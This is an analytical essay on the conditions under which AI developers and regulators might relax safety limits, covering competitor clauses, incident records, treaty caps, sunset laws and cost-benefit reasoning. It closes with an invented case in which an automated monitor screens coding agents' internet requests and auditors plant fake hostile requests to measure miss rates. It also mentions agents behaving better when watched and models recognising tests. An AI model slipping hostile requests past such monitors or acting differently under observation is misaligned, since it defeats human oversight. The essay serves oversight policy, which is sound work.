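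Even accurate judgments could add up to a large increase in risk. If six companies each face 100 attempts at misuse a year, and five let one through while the sixth lets ten through, the total is 15. If the five relax until they each let nine through, the total rises to 55, although each still lets fewer through than the sixth. The first to relax raises the total by 53%, from 15 to 23, and the last by only 17%, from 47 to 55, so each can say that it raised the total by a smaller percentage than the one before. Williams and colleagues call this gradual loosening a "boiling frog" effect. They also warn that standards could collapse suddenly if one company's defection lets many others relax at once.

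They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare systems, but they ask whether a new system is at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A competitor clause may instead compare a company with the least careful developer.

A rival's weak safeguards suggest that the total risk is higher, and a company that responds by lowering its own accepts still more risk. A company that loosened its rules because of a clean record might give that record too much weight, but the record would at least be some evidence of safety.

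### The companies' case

In its defense, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI makes the narrower argument that safeguards on its own model reduce risk less when a rival's model lacks them.

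Whether Anthropic is right depends on how much it reduces the risk from other developers and how much risk it adds itself, and nobody has measured either well. Suppose the other developers would together create ten units of risk without the careful company, and its research and example reduce this to nine. If the company adds one unit itself, the total is ten, the same as if it stopped. If it relaxes its safeguards and adds three units, the total is twelve, and the world would have been safer without it. The argument may therefore justify staying in business, but to justify weaker safeguards, the company would also have to show that it could not keep its influence without relaxing them.

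The new policy makes such a decision more visible. If Anthropic thinks that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also say when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. These disclosures should help outsiders tell whether the company lowered its risk estimate or decided to tolerate more risk. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not help them tell which happened.

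Anthropic also has stricter commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all relevant rivals can make such an argument, it will match their overall level of protection. But these commitments don't apply when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be in a close and secretive race. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet its standard unless it could invoke an exception, but now the strictest commitments often don't apply until it establishes facts about its rivals.

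Anthropic can still delay releases voluntarily. At the end of November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for laws that would slow down the whole industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

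OpenAI also wants common rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits would change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not decided where to set the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check. If every major developer followed such rules, the main argument for competitor clauses would disappear.

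### Where a track record does appear

Developers use past experience when they estimate risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend.) This resembles an argument from an incident-free record, but it relies on the company not having found a hidden fault, rather than on the absence of a catastrophe.

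Besides that claim, Anthropic cites experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained its current models, and direct tests of their behavior. It notes, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Either would weaken the evidence from earlier models.

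Amodei goes further and says that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy" of trying to lead the industry while setting a good example for it. But he says so in an essay arguing for slowing down, so this isn't a case of someone loosening a limit because of a clean record either.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may still weaken its framework for any reason, including competition or cost, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories are expected to log how and why each framework has changed.

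Neither the two state laws nor the EU Code relaxes a developer's duties after a period without incidents. The state laws apply to developers according to their revenue and the computing power they use for training, so a large company has the same duties after ten years without incidents as after one. The EU Code treats serious incidents and near misses as grounds for reassessing a developer's safety framework early, but has no matching provision for periods without them. This asymmetry favors stricter rules only mildly, because a reassessment need not lead to them.

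Williams and colleagues think the EU Code also allows a developer to consider competitors' models that anyone can download when deciding how well to protect its own from theft. This is the easiest comparison to defend, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than a free one. They are less sure that the Code allows a developer to use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards against dangerous behavior.

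Requiring a company to follow its own framework can discourage it from promising much. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which sometimes goes further. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. If regulators treat only that document as OpenAI's legal framework, the company might be able to weaken the additional safeguards in the Preparedness Framework without publishing a justification.

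### When governments might relax a limit

An international treaty could tie its limits directly to the incident record. Finke grades several possible conditions for raising a cap on training compute. He rates an absence of AI-related incidents "medium" for accuracy, "high" for verifiability and "low" for precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is rated "high" for accuracy but "medium" for verifiability.

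Under such a treaty, people would probably keep using AI systems at least as powerful as today's, so incidents could still happen. Finke considers their absence "weak evidence" that relaxing the cap is more appropriate than people had thought. Finke's main reservation is that the record would have built up under the cap, so even "medium" accuracy seems generous.

The "high" grade for verifiability is also doubtful. Finke cites a database of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A condition of no incidents would probably never be met, so governments would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to count. They would also have to decide whether to blame an AI system or the person who used it.

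Developers who want the cap raised may hide incidents, and Finke points out that someone who wants to keep it could stage them. If the condition were five years without a serious incident, staging one every five years would keep the cap in place forever. Governments could make this harder by requiring a low rate of incidents instead of none. They could also ignore deliberate incidents, but more than half of those in the database were deliberate, and misuse is one of the dangers the treaty would be meant to address.

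Finke proposes a five-year treaty during which a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing the cap, and doesn't recommend an incident count. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The cap might therefore end because governments disagreed, even if nobody had shown that the risk had fallen. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed has specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly cover withdrawal by individual countries. In 2002, for example, the United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defenses.

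Finke would also let a country withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly because a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a major AI data center so far took about four months, so a shorter notice period would give the signatories time to respond. Companies give much the same reason for their competitor clauses. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

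## What a rule for loosening AI limits would need

Relaxing a safeguard is worthwhile when the yearly benefit exceeds the added chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would cause. Since 1981, US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of their most expensive rules, according to Bennear.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and relaxing a safeguard would raise its annual probability by either 1 or 0.01 percentage points, with both equally likely. The average increase is 0.505 points, so the expected cost is $50.5 billion a year. Ten years without an incident would lower the average to about 0.48 points and the expected cost to about $48 billion, a fall of 5%. That would change the decision only if relaxing the safeguard is worth between $48 billion and $50.5 billion a year. If it is worth $20 billion, relaxing the safeguard is a bad idea both before and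 after the ten years, and if it is worth $100 billion, it is a good idea both times.

Even this estimate gives the record too much weight, because it treats the ten years as direct evidence of what would happen without the safeguard. A well-designed test can provide much stronger evidence. If a safe system is 20 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the test, a single pass cuts the expected cost to $5.7 billion, the same effect as about 300 years without an incident.

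Dividing the benefit by the cost of the catastrophe gives the highest added chance worth accepting, which for a benefit of $20 billion is 0.2% a year. This is one way to choose a risk limit without using the incident record. Some people refuse to put a price on mass death. Srivastava, for example, does not let a business benefit outweigh a prohibited harm, however small the expected loss. People who take this view have to choose the limit another way, but they still need to estimate whether the system meets it.

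### The cost of keeping a limit too long

A limit that is stricter than necessary can delay medicines and cheaper services. It can also discourage innovation before it takes effect. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patents on implants fell 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

Keeping a rule that is no longer needed can also make people less safe. If 20 of a company's 50 safety reviewers work on a danger that tests have since ruled out, only 30 are left for everything else. Staff who have obeyed a pointless rule for years may also start skipping checks that matter, which loosens the company's rules without anyone deciding which ones to loosen.

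Gans mainly argues that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. For example, an AI product might bring benefits worth $1 billion a year but have a 40% chance of also doing $3 billion of damage a year. One year of full use would reveal whether it does that damage, at an average net loss of $200 million. If the company can then withdraw a harmful product, the second year brings an average net gain of $600 million, so the product is worth trying. If it can't, the second year brings another average loss of $200 million, and it would have been better not to release the product.

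This argument works well for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, but it fails when the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself.

### When waiting pays

*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) gives the term two meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download loses flexibility. An AI catastrophe could destroy things that nobody can replace. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor might.

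Such an option can be valuable. Say that relaxing the safeguard in the first example is worth $60 billion a year, which is $9.5 billion more than the expected cost. A test due in one year will show whether the added chance is 1% or 0.01%. If it is 0.01%, relaxing is worth $59 billion a year after subtracting the expected cost. If it is 1%, the company will keep the safeguard and gain nothing. The average is $29.5 billion a year. If nobody can undo the relaxation, waiting for the test gives up $9.5 billion in the first year and gains $20 billion in every later year.

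A company that can restore the safeguard at any time has less reason to wait before relaxing it, because it can reverse the decision if the test goes badly. There is also little reason to wait if no test is coming, since another year without incidents would hardly change the estimate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about businesses adopting AI, adds a third option, a limited pilot, which costs something but lets a business learn things about its own operations that it couldn't learn by waiting.

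Economists disagree about how much society learns by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that time alone reveals whether a technology is dangerous. In their example, AI has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster. The disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using AI could not then switch back. By their formula, the chance that AI is dangerous falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. The best policy spreads AI through the whole economy over about 40 years, or almost 60 if AI improves faster, because a disaster would then do more damage.

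Quiet years are informative in this example because a disaster, if one is coming, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. If that chance were 0.1%, ten quiet years would lower the probability that a disaster is coming only from 20% to 19.8%. Gans objects that people may learn little about a technology they aren't using.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. Their regulator doesn't know what a company has learned privately and suspects it of caring too little about harm to others. They prove that this regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap with the evidence. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the cap later. The proof assumes that growth is irreversible, and it doesn't establish where the cap should be.

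Koh and Sanguanmoo also rely on a clean record when they say that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development seems premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". But a precaution can be worthwhile even if nothing happens, as fire insurance is for someone whose house never burns down.

### What should count as evidence

Before the quiet period starts, a company and its regulator should write down what evidence would justify loosening the limits and what would justify tightening them. Otherwise either side can later pick the evidence that suits it. If a company tracks 20 independent measures of safety, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A critic searching for bad results could also find one by luck.

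The rule should count relevant use rather than years. If agents had internet access in 200,000 of ten million sessions, only those 200,000 should count toward the record on internet misuse. This stops a company from earning credit while its model does harmless work. Past use also has to resemble future use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict how a car will perform in winter.

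Because catastrophes are so rare, the rule has to rely on precursors and deliberate tests. The most useful test of a safeguard compares outcomes with and without it. In Srivastava's invented example, 12 out of 40 failures cause harm without the safeguard, and one out of 80 does with it. The safeguard seems to prevent about 96% of the harm, but with so few trials, a cautious estimate is at least 59%. A company that wants to drop a safeguard must instead show that it does little, which takes a large trial because a small one can easily miss a real effect.

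An incident-free record also needs proof that someone would have noticed a real incident, such as results from planted ones. Srivastava would count human oversight as a safeguard only if someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload and the reviewer has the power to block the action.

### Small steps and a way back

Even good evidence can be wrong, so each loosening of the limits should be small enough that a mistake would be survivable. The FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly up to 120 minutes from an airport before it allowed 180. One way to set the size of each step is the confidence horizon, which permits only as much new use as the record supports.

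The old safeguard should return automatically if a trigger is met, because managers who approved the looser rule will be reluctant to admit a mistake. In Bishop and colleagues' method, a single mishap destroys all confidence in the system. This makes sense early on, since a car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometers has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000. But the same car has about a 50% chance of an accident within 70 million kilometers, so a mature system needs a trigger based on the rate of incidents, though a single incident of the very worst kind should still be enough.

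A more capable model needs a new case, but some of the old evidence still applies. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence should list what it depends on, such as the model, its tools or its permissions. The evidence becomes invalid after a major change to a critical dependency but remains valid after a minor change to a peripheral one. A company could then replace its model without retesting its login system. Srivastava admits that the scheme doesn't handle small changes that add up to a large one, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

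### Expiry dates

Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and in public. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, similarly argues that laws that expire give lawmakers a set time to use new information and are especially suitable for newly recognized risks.

If an AI limit has an expiry date, it loosens when nobody acts, whereas an expiry date on permission to operate under a looser rule brings back the stricter one. A US ban on certain assault weapons, for example, lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, although some members had proposed making it permanent. Congress didn't have to conclude that the weapons had become less dangerous for the ban to end.

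Letting the permission expire is safer when the danger is a catastrophe, but a regulator that fears blame could let every permission lapse and so recreate the regulatory ratchet. The rule should therefore make the regulator decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons. If the developer has submitted its evidence on time and no trigger has been met, the permission could continue for a few months while the regulator finishes its review.

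Expiry dates also attract lobbyists. Kysar (2011) argues that temporary laws let politicians extract more from interest groups, make planning harder and seldom give lawmakers better information. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, makes the same complaint about lobbying over expiring tax breaks. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's argument is compelling for taxes but that she applies it too broadly.

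AI limits do resemble tax breaks in that a few companies have a lot of money at stake. Finke expects that the end of a treaty would give such groups a date to focus their lobbying on. Criteria written years earlier would leave them less to argue about, though they could still lobby to change the criteria.

Reviews can also become routine. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that US states seem to have gained most from the first few rounds of reviewing their agencies, before the agencies learned how to survive a review. The underlying study measured economic output, not safety, and its main estimate, a 27% rise in output per person within ten years, is hard to believe and shrinks under stricter comparisons. But it is plausible that repeated reviews become less effective, and the institute sensibly recommends making renewal an active decision with a real chance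 of refusal.

### When honesty is expensive

If reporting a precursor can trigger a return to stricter limits, companies have a reason to hide precursors. Suppose a looser rule saves a company $50 million a year, and reporting a precursor has a 30% chance of bringing the old rule back for a year. Reporting then costs the company $15 million on average. If auditors discover one hidden precursor in ten, the fine for hiding one has to exceed $150 million to make reporting less expensive than hiding. If they discover half, the fine has to exceed $30 million.

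The rule should treat a reported precursor much more leniently than a concealed one. A reported precursor could count toward an allowed rate, while a concealed one would end the company's permission to operate under looser limits. Some triggers can also use measures that are harder to manipulate, such as the share of planted incidents that a company's monitors catch. If reports suddenly fall without explanation, the regulator should send auditors before giving the company any credit for the drop.

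### An invented case

A company's coding agents work in a closed environment, and a person must approve or refuse each request for something from the internet. This happens in six million sessions a year, and each wait costs about $80 in delayed work. The company wants to let an automated monitor decide alone in a quarter of these sessions, which would save $120 million a year.

The company's overall risk limit is one in 10,000 a year. It assigns a tenth of this, or one in 100,000, to catastrophes that begin with a *hostile request*, meaning a request that would help an agent do something unauthorized. It assumes that one in 10,000 hostile requests that get through would lead to a catastrophe. No test can confirm this assumption, so the company publishes it for others to dispute.

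The company wrote its criteria a year ago. Since then, its staff have searched the logs of all six million sessions and found no real hostile requests. The search found 83 of the 100 fake ones that auditors had planted, so at 95% confidence it finds at least 75% of hostile requests. The record therefore counts as 4.5 million fully checked sessions, and the zero-failure bound is one hostile request in 1.5 million sessions. The auditors also sent 300 fake requests through the approval process. The monitor alone missed ten, which puts its true miss rate below 6%. People working with the monitor missed none, which puts their true miss rate below 1%.

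| | People approve everything | Monitor decides alone in a quarter | Monitor decides alone in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests a year, at most | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Number that get through | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Chance of catastrophe a year | 4 in a million | 9 in a million | 24 in a million |

The rule lets the monitor decide alone in a quarter of sessions but not in all of them. The change adds at most 5 in a million to the yearly risk. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that is worth $50 million a year, less than the $120 million saved. The record counts even though people were approving requests the whole time, because their approval made a hostile request less dangerous but probably no less frequent. (An agent might behave better if it knows that a person will look, which is another reason to start with a quarter.)

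The permission lasts a year and ends at once if a hostile request gets through. If the monitor or a person blocks one, the company repeats the calculation. One blocked request within about the first five months would push the estimate over the limit, and people would have to approve everything again. Later in the year, the record would be long enough to keep the estimate within the limit despite one blocked request. A second clean year would let the monitor decide alone in three quarters of sessions.

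All of this depends on the assumed figure of one in 10,000. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the company would exceed its limit even with people approving everything.

Six months later, the company replaces the model with a more capable one and asks to keep its permission. It points to nine million sessions without a hostile request, but only 300,000 of them involved the new model. When auditors used the new model to write more convincing fake requests, the monitor missed 60 out of 300, so its true miss rate could be as high as 25%. At that rate, the 300,000 sessions are worth 225,000 fully checked ones, and there could be as many as one hostile request in every 75,000 sessions. A quarter of a year's sessions could then include 20 hostile requests, of which five would get through. The chance of catastrophe could be 500 in a million, or 50 times the limit, so the request fails under the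 rule.

The new model could not take over all six million sessions even if people approved every request, because the estimate would be 80 in a million. If the company retires the old model, it can run the new one in only 750,000 sessions a year, an eighth of its usual traffic. This is a harsh limit for a model that may be perfectly safe. The company could build the record faster by running millions of sessions on isolated computers with a stored copy of the web, but those sessions would count only if the model behaves there as it does in real use.
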